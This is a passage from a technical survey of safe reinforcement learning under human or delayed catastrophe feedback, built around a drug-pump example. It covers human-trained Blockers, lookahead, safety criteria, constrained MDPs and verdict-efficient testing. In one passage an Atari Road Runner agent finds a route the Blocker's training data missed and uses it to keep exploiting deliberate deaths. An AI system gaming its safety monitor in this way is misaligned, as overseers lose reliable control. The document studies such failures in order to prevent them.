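In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used recordings of people who already knew how to move about safely. The task was to collect apples in a simulated three-dimensional arena, and in one version the agent could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, and a neural network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action. A contractor then watched short videos of behaviour generated by this network and drew a curve to show how good or bad each moment was.

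The first videos came from random actions. For the second round, the researchers searched for imagined behaviour that the learned reward model rated very high or very low, which could expose its mistakes. The two rounds of judging took 10 hours. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), which introduced the method, also collects judgments on situations that are unlikely but informative.

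In the version with open edges, the whole process caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the remaining falls happened while the contractors were exploring, and Rahtz and colleagues think more careful people could nearly eliminate them. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. Removing the contractors' unsafe recordings made no significant difference to its safety, so the agent could have learned about the edge without anyone falling. But people still had to explore the arena first, and nobody knows how to do that safely for some dangers.

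### Blocking an action before it takes effect

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried the second arrangement on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched a slowed-down game for about four hours. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training, at full speed.

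The researchers defined a catastrophe in Pong as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as the player shooting its own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games while the agent learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

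Road Runner was harder. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but an agent that died at the right moment could repeat part of that level and score more points. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The Blocker's training data had included nothing like it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths to 0.0001 per frame, one-fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

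Saunders and colleagues also tested an agent that was penalized but not blocked, and it never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone but kept forgetting how bad entering it was. When they switched off learning and made the agent always choose its preferred action, it stopped trying to enter the zone. So when a verdict arrives after the action, an agent can repeat a catastrophe even if it has already learned from the verdict.

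Supervision took a long time because catastrophes were rare. The time needed is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per judgement, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four and a half hours. A trained agent attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days.

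The catastrophes in all three games were what Saunders and colleagues call locally avoidable, meaning the agent can avert them just before they happen. They point out that losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the critical error may come hundreds of frames earlier. In that case blocking the last action doesn't help, just as blocking the pump's third dose doesn't.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) changed this by adding lookahead to the Blocker. Before each action, the system uses a learned model to simulate several further steps of the agent's current policy. If the simulation reaches a catastrophe, a planner takes over early and searches for a safer action. People label only the danger itself, such as an obstacle, and the simulations determine when the agent has to turn away.

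Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on a puck that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. With strong brakes, the puck could stop in one step, and blocking in the style of Saunders and colleagues worked. With weak brakes, a puck at top speed needed 13 steps to stop, and that method often blocked it too late. With the method that looked ahead, there were almost no catastrophes in either case. But its simulation has to be long enough for the task, and they offer no theoretical guarantee.

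Wang and Zhang leave out the live supervisor and learn an approximation of the kernel from recorded data. In each round, a recorded step counts as safe if it broke no rule and led to a state retained in the previous round. Their system then checks the actions that a separately trained policy proposes. It kept the average level of violations within the limit on all 17 simulated robotics and driving tasks, but that limit still allows some violations. Their guarantee for the learned set assumes deterministic transitions, small estimation errors and enough examples of safe ways to continue.

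### A label right after each step

*Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) studies a learner that receives a noisy label, safe or unsafe, after taking an action. Its algorithm, LoBiSaRL, must keep the probability of any unsafe action in the rest of the episode below a chosen level. Requiring only that the next action be safe would not achieve this, because the learner could still reach a state where no action is safe. The paper gives the example of a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour one metre from a brick wall, where even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action.

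An unsafe label comes too late to prevent the action it describes, so LoBiSaRL has to predict the labels. It can do so because of four assumptions:

- The probability of a safe label depends on a score, which is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Only the weights are unknown.
- The curve that turns scores into probabilities is smooth and never becomes completely flat in the relevant range.
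- Similar states and actions have similar features, with a known limit on how fast the features can change.
- The designer knows a conservative policy that changes the state only a little at each step, such as driving slowly at a constant speed. The further an action departs from this policy, the more the state may change.

At each step, the algorithm calculates the lowest plausible score of an action. It then subtracts the most that the score could fall by the end of the episode, and takes the action only if the result is still high enough. Suppose 20 steps remain and the total risk should be about 1%. Each step may have a risk of at most 0.05%, which requires a score of at least 7.6 if the curve is a sigmoid. If the score could fall by 0.1 per step even under the conservative policy, it must be at least 9.6 now. Departing from the conservative policy raises the requirement further.

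Wachi and colleagues tested this in 100 random grid worlds, where the agent moved in the intended direction 80% of the time. LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. A method that checked only the next action earned 86% but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. The researchers generated the safety labels from the kind of model LoBiSaRL assumes, so the test does not show what happens when that assumption is wrong. Even when the assumption is right, 100 runs without an unsafe action are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% per run.

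The pump would be a poor fit for the algorithm. A single unit can turn a safe dose into an overdose, so the score has to change steeply from one dose to the next. Even a pump that always gives 1 changes its state by more than one unit when it moves from 0,2 to 2,1. The algorithm would have to allow for a steep fall at every remaining step, so it could approve almost nothing. The algorithm suits systems in which danger builds up gradually and the score falls well before catastrophe becomes unavoidable.

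### Why delay is usually cheap

Much of learning theory treats late feedback as a minor problem. In the model from *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013), the learner makes a decision at each step and receives feedback on it some steps later, and it has to keep making decisions in the meantime.

They give a general way to handle delayed feedback. The learner runs several copies of an ordinary algorithm and gives each new decision to a copy that is not waiting for feedback. If feedback always takes 24 steps, 25 copies are enough, and over 10,000 steps each makes 400 decisions. If the ordinary algorithm has regret √n after n decisions, the copies together have regret 25 × √400 = 500, compared with √10,000 = 100 without the delay. The average regret per decision still shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

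That calculation covers adversarial problems, where outcomes may follow any pattern. When outcomes come from a fixed distribution, the delay only adds a term of about the largest number of answers outstanding at once, which is 24 in the example, however long the run lasts.

Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for learners that act over many steps per episode. The extra regret is proportional to the average delay and, apart from logarithmic factors, does not grow with the number of episodes. For adversarial losses, Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, achieve extra regret of order √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. Their algorithm also delays feedback deliberately by evaluating each policy with data from later episodes, which improves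 its bound for problems that had no delay. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) also gives extra regret of order √D for the simpler problem of choosing repeatedly among fixed options.

### When one catastrophe ends the run

These results rely on the usual assumptions that exclude traps. In Kulkarni and colleagues' model, the loss per step is between 0 and 1, and every episode starts from the same state. The agent can then lose about thirty episodes' worth of reward from thirty missing answers. If one decision can lose all the remaining reward, a single missing answer can ruin the whole run, and the regret bound no longer guarantees anything.

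Suppose a hospital starts ten new patients a day on pumps that begin with 2,2, and the first verdict arrives after three days. By then, thirty patients have had an overdose. Averaged over the next 10,000 patients, the harm from the delay is tiny, so the learner succeeds by the standard of ordinary theory, but under Christiano's protocol it has failed from the first patient on. If the hospital treated patients one at a time and received each verdict immediately, only one would have an overdose, but a verdict on real treatment would still come too late to prevent that one.

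The late verdict does help patients who have not started yet, as well as those on other pumps with the same program that have not yet given their second dose. The hospital can therefore start one pump and wait for the verdict before it starts the next. That limits the harm from this mistake to one patient, but the hospital treats far fewer people in the meantime.

Waiting works only if the hospital knows how long a verdict can take. Howson and colleagues need only a finite average delay, because a few very late answers hardly affect total regret. An average of three days is not enough for the hospital. If some harms take months to appear, three days without a verdict do not show that the first patient is safe, and the same mistake may happen with the second pump.

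## No catastrophe at all or a bounded chance of one

Christiano's protocol ends at the first catastrophe and measures a learner by its probability of reaching one, but sets no limit on that probability. Some theorists require it to be zero. Others accept a small chance over the agent's lifetime, a limited number of catastrophes on average, or a rate that falls towards zero as the agent learns. A drug pump can meet the weakest of these standards and still cause a thousand overdoses.

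### Five criteria

Let N be the number of catastrophic steps in a run of T steps. P stands for probability and E for expected value.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case | N = 0 in every history the policy can produce in any allowed environment |
| Almost-sure | P(N = 0) = 1 in the actual environment |
| Lifetime | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ |
| Expected-number | E[N] ≤ d |
| Vanishing-rate | E[N]/T → 0 as T grows |

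Christiano's model assumes that some policies meet the worst-case criterion. Such a policy is also almost surely safe, and an almost surely safe policy meets the lifetime criterion for every δ. Neither implication holds in reverse. Always taking action a is almost surely safe in one of Kosoy's two environments but fatal in the other, so it doesn't meet the worst-case criterion. A pump that overdoses one patient in 1,000 meets a lifetime limit of 1% but isn't almost surely safe.

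The expected number fits less neatly into this order. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to the lifetime risk by adding up the risks of the single steps:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ P(catastrophe at step 1) + … + P(catastrophe at step T) = E[N]

An expected number of failures of at most 0.01 therefore guarantees a lifetime risk of at most 1%. But a lifetime risk of 1% guarantees only an expected number of at most 0.01T, because a run that fails may do so at all T steps. If one pump gives 50 overdoses to 1% of its patients and another gives a single overdose to half of its patients, both cause an average of 0.5 overdoses per patient, but their lifetime risks are 1% and 50%. The two measures are equal if each episode ends at its first failure, as in Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*,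 because the number of failures, N, is then either 0 or 1.

If the expected number of catastrophes in T steps stays below a fixed limit d for every T, the average rate is at most d/T, which approaches zero as T grows. Limiting the chance of any catastrophe over the agent's lifetime doesn't ensure this. For example, a pump with a 1% chance of a fault that makes every dose an overdose has an average overdose rate of 1% per dose, however long it runs.

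Almost-sure limits can also apply to a total, such as a lifetime dose of 100 units. Wachi and colleagues show that such a limit is equivalent to limiting each step to what remains of the total. After 99 units, the pump may give at most 1 more. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) proves that checking whether an action is compatible with almost-sure safety under a given policy amounts to finding the probability of a forbidden transition. It concludes that the learner needs a damage signal in addition to its reward.

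### How small risks add up

If the risk of catastrophe at each step is p, given that none has happened before, the risk over a lifetime of T steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is one in 10,000 and T is 100,000, a catastrophe is about 99.995% likely, and the expected number of catastrophes is 10. To keep the lifetime risk to 1% for the same T, the risk per step must be about one in 10 million.

In an endless run, the total chance of catastrophe can approach certainty even if the risk at each step keeps falling. If the risk at step t is 0.01/t, the total chance is about 13% after a million steps and tends to 100%, though extremely slowly. If the risk is 0.006/t², the total chance stays below 1% forever.

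The vanishing-rate criterion is much weaker. A learner that causes √T catastrophes in T steps meets it, because its average rate falls toward zero even though the total keeps growing. After a million steps it has caused 1,000 catastrophes, a rate of one in 1,000. After 100 million steps it has caused 10,000, a rate of one in 10,000.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build the distinction into their objective. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, instead of adding or averaging them, to get the chance of avoiding it for the whole run. A learner with a 0.99 chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 10,000 steps has an average of 0.99 but a product of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. They want the learner's regret, which is how far its product falls short of a mentor's, to be subconstant and not just sublinear, so it must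 shrink to zero as the run gets longer.

The protection a lifetime limit gives also depends on whether it covers each agent separately or all of them together. If 1,000 hospitals each run a pump with an independent 1% lifetime risk of an overdose, the chance of at least one overdose is about 99.996%. To show with 95% confidence that one pump's lifetime risk is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 complete runs without an overdose. At 100,000 doses per run, that is 30 million doses.

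### Constrained decision processes and zero violation

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses the expected-number criterion or a version of it. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) to each step and a limit τ, and the agent must

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ τ

If the cost is 1 for a catastrophic step and 0 otherwise, the total cost is N, the number of catastrophic steps. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also lists versions of the constraint that discount later costs, limit the average cost per step, or require the total to stay below the limit with a given probability.

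Expected cost is popular because it has the same mathematical form as expected reward. An algorithm can subtract λ times the cost from the reward and maximise the result by ordinary methods, adjusting λ until the agent meets the limit. Lifetime probabilities are harder to handle directly. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces them with cumulative costs and tightens the limits enough to keep the lifetime risk below δ up to a chosen horizon. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out that the two kinds of limit are not equivalent, and they use the lifetime probability itself. They prove that during training the policy exceeds its permitted risk by at most a small margin, which depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs. This guarantee can fail, with a probability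 proportional to the number of policy updates, and a designer has to add that probability to the permitted risk. If the guarantee holds with probability 99% and permits a lifetime risk of 1%, the overall risk may be nearly 2%.

Some papers promise "zero constraint violation" while the agent is still learning. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the agent a strictly safe policy, whose expected cost c⁰ is below τ, and tell it that cost. The agent follows this policy until it has gathered enough data. After that, it estimates rewards optimistically and costs pessimistically, and chooses the most rewarding policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, it stays within the limit in all K episodes. For S states, A actions and H steps per episode, its regret, ignoring logarithmic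 factors and for a margin τ − c⁰ below 1, is at most of order

H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c⁰) + H⁵S³A/(τ − c⁰)²

"Zero violation" means that the expected cost never exceeds τ, which must be positive, so catastrophes can still happen. If τ is 0.01 overdoses per episode, a pump can cause about 100 overdoses in 10,000 episodes without a violation. Lowering τ weakens the guarantee on reward. If the known policy never causes an overdose (c⁰ = 0), reducing τ from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the first term of the regret bound by 100 and the second by 10,000. The theorem no longer applies at τ = 0, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

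If the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists but not which one it is, a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps the total violation below a constant that doesn't depend on K. This total lets cautious episodes offset dangerous ones. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object to this because avoiding a later collision does not repair an earlier crash. They count only the amount by which each episode exceeds its limit, and they let an adversary choose the losses. The bounds omit logarithmic factors, and X is the number of states, A the number of actions, L the number of steps per episode and T the number of episodes.

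| What the learner knows | Total violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy meets the limits | L·X·√(AT) | L·X·√(AT) |
| A strictly safe policy and its costs, with margin d < 1 | Zero | L³·X·√(AT)/d² |
| Some strictly safe policy exists, with best margin ρ < 1 | A constant that grows as 1/ρ⁴ | L³·X·√(AT)/ρ², plus a similar constant |

To stay within the limits from the start, the learner chooses at random between the known safe policy and a more promising one. If episodes have L steps, the limit on expected cost is α and the safe policy's expected cost is β, the learner follows the safe policy in the first episode with probability (L − α)/(L − β). For episodes of 10 steps, a limit of 0.01 and a safe policy with zero cost, this probability is 0.999. The learner therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying the other policy in the first episode, which could cause an overdose at all ten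 steps. Even then, the expected cost would be 10/1,000 = 0.01, so the guarantee would hold even if a patient had ten overdoses. With a limit of zero, the learner would always follow the safe policy and never try anything new.

Stradi and colleagues also show that some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. On some problems, any learner whose total violation grows more slowly than √T has regret of at least order √T/ρ, where ρ is the best achievable margin. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) give a learner that first searches for a policy with a larger margin than the known policy's margin d, staying within the limits throughout, and then uses it as its new safe policy. Its regret is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), which they prove is optimal up to logarithmic factors. With a million episodes, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, this expression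 is 2,200, whereas √T/d, the order they prove for the earlier algorithm with a sharper analysis, is 100,000. But if the limit is 0.001 catastrophes per episode, ρ can't exceed 0.001, because the number of catastrophes can't be negative. Then √T/ρ is at least 1,000√T, which exceeds the number of episodes until there have been a million.

Plaut and colleagues consider the assumptions behind these results strong. The agent must know a strictly safe policy in advance and observe the safety costs, and the environment must reset the agent regularly. On the first point, Stradi and colleagues reply that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no limit. The original pump has one, since it can always give 0, but a car in moving traffic may not.

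### Learning without a single mistake

A learner can avoid catastrophe entirely if it has the right knowledge and a judge to ask. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) give the learner a policy that is always safe and a set of candidate rules for identifying unsafe actions, and they assume that one of the rules is true. Between episodes, the learner may ask a judge whether an action would be safe in a state it has already visited. It follows only policies that are safe under every candidate rule consistent with the answers so far, and it looks for reachable states where the remaining rules disagree.

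For the pump, suppose the learner knows that three consecutive doses must not exceed some total k, but knows only that k is a whole number from 0 to 6. It starts by giving only 0s. After 0,0 it asks about a dose of 2, and the judge passes it. The learner can now safely give 2 and reach 0,2, where it asks about another 2, and the judge passes that too. It can then reach 2,2, where it asks about a dose of 1, and the judge condemns it. A total of 4 is safe and 5 is not, so k = 4, and no patient has had an overdose.

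Bennett and colleagues state that their learner is certain, not just highly likely, to take no unsafe action. This holds only if the true rule is among the candidates. If the judge also condemned more than 20 units in any twenty doses, none of the seven candidate rules would be true. The learner could then keep repeating 2,2,0 without asking again and give 28 units in twenty doses.

Without such knowledge, even a perfect mentor may not be enough. In Theorem E.3 of Plaut and colleagues' paper, a learner receives a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and must choose action 0 or 1. The mentor takes action 1 if the number falls in a certain interval and 0 otherwise. Any departure from the mentor's choice is a catastrophe. The learner may ask the mentor what to do, but the number of questions must grow more slowly than the number of steps T.

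The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections and picks one at random as the mentor's interval. If the learner can ask g questions, there are √((g + 1)T) sections, which is far more than g but far fewer than T. The learner therefore probably never asks about the mentor's interval, although some inputs almost certainly fall there. If it takes action 0 in every section it hasn't asked about, it errs in the mentor's interval, and if it takes action 1 in one of those sections, it has almost certainly picked the wrong section.

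With a million steps and 999 questions, there are about 31,600 sections. On average, about 32 inputs fall in the special section, but the learner has about a 97% chance of never asking about it. As the number of steps T grows, the probability of a catastrophe tends to 1, although the mentor never causes one.

In the same example, a learner that always takes action 0 errs only about 32 times in a million steps, an average rate of 0.003% that keeps falling as T grows, but it is almost certain to fail the lifetime criterion. Raising the allowed chance of catastrophe from zero to 1%, or even to 50%, would not help any learner here. A learner needs to be able to ask more questions, or it needs a safe default action or some assurance that what is safe for one input is nearly safe for similar ones. Plaut and colleagues' main theorems rely on the last of these.

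### Whether to insist on zero

The argument for allowing no chance of catastrophe is that an optimiser will use any chance it is allowed if doing so raises its score. In the six-dose episodes described earlier, the best safe pump scores 2/3, and a pump that always gives 2 scores 1 but causes an overdose. If the lifetime probability of an overdose can be at most δ, the best policy is to always give 2 with probability δ and act safely otherwise, for an average score of 2/3 + δ/3. With δ at 1%, the pump deliberately overdoses one patient in a hundred to raise its average score by 0.0033. A zero standard rules out this policy, and nobody has to decide how much reward an overdose is worth.

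A designer can answer that this reward is badly chosen, because it counts more drug as better even after an overdose. A better reward would reduce the incentive but might not remove it, since risky behaviour often brings some benefit, such as a faster journey. A more serious objection is that a zero standard treats catastrophe as infinitely bad. If every available action carries some risk, such a standard gives no reason to prefer a risk of one in a billion to a risk of one in two.

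*Online Learning 2*, Carey's post about an idea of the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor's, describes a learner that maximises reward minus a penalty, which is the catastrophic risk divided by a small risk tolerance. If the tolerance is one in a million, a risk of one in a million cancels a whole unit of reward. A pump that scores 1 with a risk of one in 10 million then gets 0.9, which beats the safe pump's 2/3. Over 10 million episodes, that pump has about a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the comments, a reader treated the target probability of catastrophe as zero, and the reply was that the method aims at a specific trade-off between catastrophe and reward.

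Supporters of a bounded standard argue that a zero chance of catastrophe is often unattainable. Bharadhwaj and colleagues study an agent that learns about danger only from a signal that it has failed. Because it must fail a few times to learn what is dangerous, they limit the probability of failure in each episode. Their agent deliberately overestimates the danger of each action and checks up to 100 candidates for one below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In simulated robotics tasks, it caused up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods. Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero on safety violations may ruin performance, and Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually reduce reward. A zero standard can also force inaction, as in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example of a car that could never leave the parking lot.

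But these objections don't apply equally to every zero standard. The car is stuck only if the judge looks at outcomes, and a judge of decisions could still demand zero careless decisions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agent has to fail because nobody tells it about danger beforehand, whereas Bennett and colleagues' learner can ask. If the judge must look at outcomes and the agent can't ask about danger, a bounded standard may be unattainable too, as Theorem E.3 shows.

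The two standards can also work together. A proof of zero catastrophes holds only if its assumptions do. Suppose a hospital is 99% confident that the true dosing rule is among Bennett and colleagues' candidates. The pump will never break the rule if it is among them, so the hospital's overall risk is at most 1%. The hospital can reasonably demand zero catastrophes in that case, and the remaining risk is that the true rule isn't a candidate. Making the pump more cautious within the model doesn't reduce that risk, so the hospital has to look for rules the candidates leave out.

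### Safety relative to a reference policy

A relative standard compares the agent with a reference policy, which avoids having to choose a fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. If a human doctor has a 95% chance of getting through a year without a fatal error and the agent's regret is at most 1 percentage point, the agent's chance is at least 94%. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is also relative to a mentor. An agent that can copy the reference policy exactly can always meet this standard, even where some risk is unavoidable.

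The comparison has to be about catastrophe. Liu and colleagues mention conservative bandits, problems in which the learner's total reward must stay above a fixed percentage of a baseline policy's. A pump could meet a 90% requirement and still overdose patients if its reward didn't reflect the harm.

A relative standard also depends on how safe the reference is. Suppose the mentor has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each of 100,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is then about 0.00005, so an agent that is certain to cause one has a regret of only about 0.00005 and counts as almost as safe as its mentor.

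## How many verdicts a learner needs

Plaut and colleagues showed that a learner whose mentor answers questions with actions can cause a catastrophe if it is allowed too few questions. A judge answers only "catastrophic" or "harmless", and a person may need minutes to read one transcript, so a method that needs too many verdicts can be unusable. The number needed ranges from about ten to more than anyone could give in a lifetime, depending on how the learner picks its questions and what it knows beforehand.

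### Unlimited verdicts

Christiano starts with an ordinary online learning algorithm, A, and hardens it before each real episode:

1. Run A in every possible environment and submit each transcript to the judge.
2. If the judge condemns a transcript, add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If the judge condemns none, start the real episode.

Suppose for simplicity that A acts deterministically within an episode. When the loop ends, no environment can lead A into a catastrophe, so the real episode is safe.

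Christiano says that the loop must end if A is competent. The number of corrections is at most the time A needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes. He calls the proof easy and leaves it out, but regret supplies one. In each correction, A scores −1 where the best safe policy would have scored at least 0, so its regret rises by at least 1. In a real episode, A may happen to beat that policy, which lowers its regret by at most 1. After M corrections and K real episodes, the regret is therefore at least M − K. If A's regret after n episodes never exceeds R(n), then

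M ≤ K + R(M + K)

Since R is sublinear, M is bounded. If R(n) = 10√n, for instance, A needs at most 100 corrections before its first real episode. The bound R has to hold even for environments chosen to make A fail, because the search chooses them that way.

A hundred corrections can still take an enormous number of verdicts, because before the real episode starts, the judge has to pass every transcript A could produce. Suppose the pump chooses each dose after a blood pressure reading that is low, normal or high. An episode of 20 doses then has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of readings, and an overdose might follow only one of them. At one verdict per second, judging them all once takes about 110 years, and each additional reading triples that. Christiano proposes replacing this search with an adversary, a second agent that learns to act as the environment and steer A into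 catastrophe, though he doubts that this can work on its own.

### Waiting for a catastrophe to turn up

A tester could instead take random histories from ordinary use and ask the judge about each. If a fraction p of histories is catastrophic, the chance that N independent ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After N harmless histories, the tester can be 95% confident that p is below 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when a series of operations has had no complications.

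To certify that a pump overdoses fewer than one patient in a million, a doctor has to read about three million logs and find all of them harmless. At a minute per log, that is 25 years of full-time work. If one of N logs contains an overdose, the upper bound on the overdose rate rises to about 4.7/N, and the doctor needs 4.7 million logs.

If the designer repairs the pump after that overdose, the earlier verdicts apply to a machine that no longer exists. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether testers could avoid starting again by extrapolating from the effect of past repairs. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. In one program, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend,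 the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Testing without repairs would also take too long, because one copy of a system that met the target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed, and 10,000 copies tested together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that acts rarely in use but runs quickly in testing. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years shrink to 1.3 years. A simulated pump that gives one dose a day would qualify, but only if the judge is also a program, because a human would take far longer to read the logs than the simulation would take to produce them.

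Random checking also teaches the learner less as the learner improves and attempts fewer catastrophes. The Pong agent that Saunders and colleagues supervised rarely attempted one after its first 200,000 frames.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses the same problem, that even billions of samples may contain no catastrophe, and proposes examining the network instead. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. The estimate depends heavily on independence, because the probability would be 1% if the features always occurred together. The judge must also be a neural network, so that the calculation can run through the agent and the judge together. In experiments,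 the method had not yet outperformed importance sampling, an older technique that samples more often where catastrophes are likely and then reweights the results to correct for this.

### Sampling from a guess about the danger

Taylor and Carey's scheme in *Online Learning 2* is a form of importance sampling. The learner has K options, or arms, such as K candidate programs for the pump. It explores for a while, then picks one arm to deploy. In situation x, arm i earns a reward R(x,i) between 0 and b and carries a catastrophic risk C(x,i). Its payoff is R(x,i) − C(x,i)/τ, where τ is the risk tolerance.

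If the learner samples situations as often as they occur in real use, payoffs can be anywhere between −1/τ and b. A standard algorithm then finds an arm within ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, after a number of samples of order

K · (b + 1/τ)² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

With a tolerance of one in a million, the squared factor is about 10¹².

To avoid this, the learner uses a guess about where each arm is dangerous. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, and qᵢ(x) its probability given that arm i causes a catastrophe. The learner doesn't know qᵢ, but it has a guess q̂ᵢ that contains a grain of truth:

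q̂ᵢ(x) ≥ qᵢ(x)/a for every situation x

The constant a is known. Suppose the designers suspect ten rare sensor faults, and exactly one of them makes a program give an overdose. If they test all ten equally often, a is 10, however rare that fault is in real use.

The learner draws one situation from p to measure the reward, and another, x′, from q̂ᵢ to measure the risk. It then subtracts the penalty

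min( a(ε + b), p(x′)C(x′,i) / (q̂ᵢ(x′)τ) )

Without the cap a(ε + b), this penalty would equal the true one on average, because dividing by q̂ᵢ corrects for oversampling dangerous situations. The cap keeps the range of payoffs small, and the proof shows that it can't mislead the learner. If c is the arm's average risk in real use, then p(x)C(x,i) = c·qᵢ(x), so the grain of truth limits the uncapped penalty to at most ac/τ. The cap can therefore take effect only if c/τ is greater than ε + b. For an arm that dangerous, even the capped penalty averages at least ε + b, which leaves an average payoff of at most −ε. The post assumes that some arm carries no risk. That arm scores at least 0, so the learner still rejects the dangerous one.

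The number of samples is now of order

K · (b + a(ε + b))² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

which no longer contains τ. With b = 1, ε = 0.1 and a = 10, the squared factor falls from 10¹² to 144. With a guess ten times worse, it is still only about 12,000.

In the comments on *Online Learning 2*, Christiano questioned whether this needed a bandit algorithm. He thought that checking each arm repeatedly would give a similar result, with the number of verdicts proportional to a instead of a². Taylor replied that the square was almost certainly unnecessary and sketched a way to reduce it, but objected that repeated checks would bring back the dependence on 1/τ. Christiano explained that he meant checks on situations drawn from the guess, not from real use. Taylor then agreed that the two methods coincide when the tolerance is zero.

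In Christiano's version, if an arm is dangerous, each draw from the guess has at least a 1/a chance of landing where it is dangerous. By the same reasoning as the 3/N rule, about 3a clean draws rule out danger with 95% confidence. With ten suspected faults, that is about 30 draws. The guess greatly reduces the number of draws needed, and the choice of algorithm matters much less.

According to the post, it may be very difficult to find a guess with a grain of truth for every arm and every situation. If the overdoses come from an eleventh fault that nobody suspected, no finite a satisfies the assumption, and no number of draws will find that fault. The learner also has to know p, and its exploration has to be harmless, either because it happens in a simulation or because overseers only evaluate what each arm would do.

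A follow-up, *Online Learning 3*, drops the separate exploration phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks at each step. The learner picks an arm and then decides at random whether to deploy it or only test it. A test reveals the reward and risk but earns nothing. Over T steps, both the regret and the number of tests are of order T^(5/6), whatever the tolerance. For a million steps that is 100,000 tests, ignoring constant factors. The post's goal is to get close to T^(2/3), or 10,000. The learner needs estimates of how often to test. No estimate may be too low, and their total may be too high by at most a constant factor. Given such estimates, the learner never deploys an arm whose risk at that step exceeds T^(1/6) times the tolerance, or ten times the tolerance when T is a million.

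### Asking only where the answer is open

Bennett and colleagues' algorithm, SABRE, reduces the number of questions in another way. It avoids every unsafe action by starting from a safe policy and a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. Between episodes, it can ask only about states it has already visited, because a state may be something like a camera image, and nobody can list every possible image in advance.

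At any point, several rules may fit all the verdicts so far. The region of disagreement is the set of states where these rules differ on some action. A question about any other state gives the learner no new information, since all the remaining rules, including the true one, agree there.

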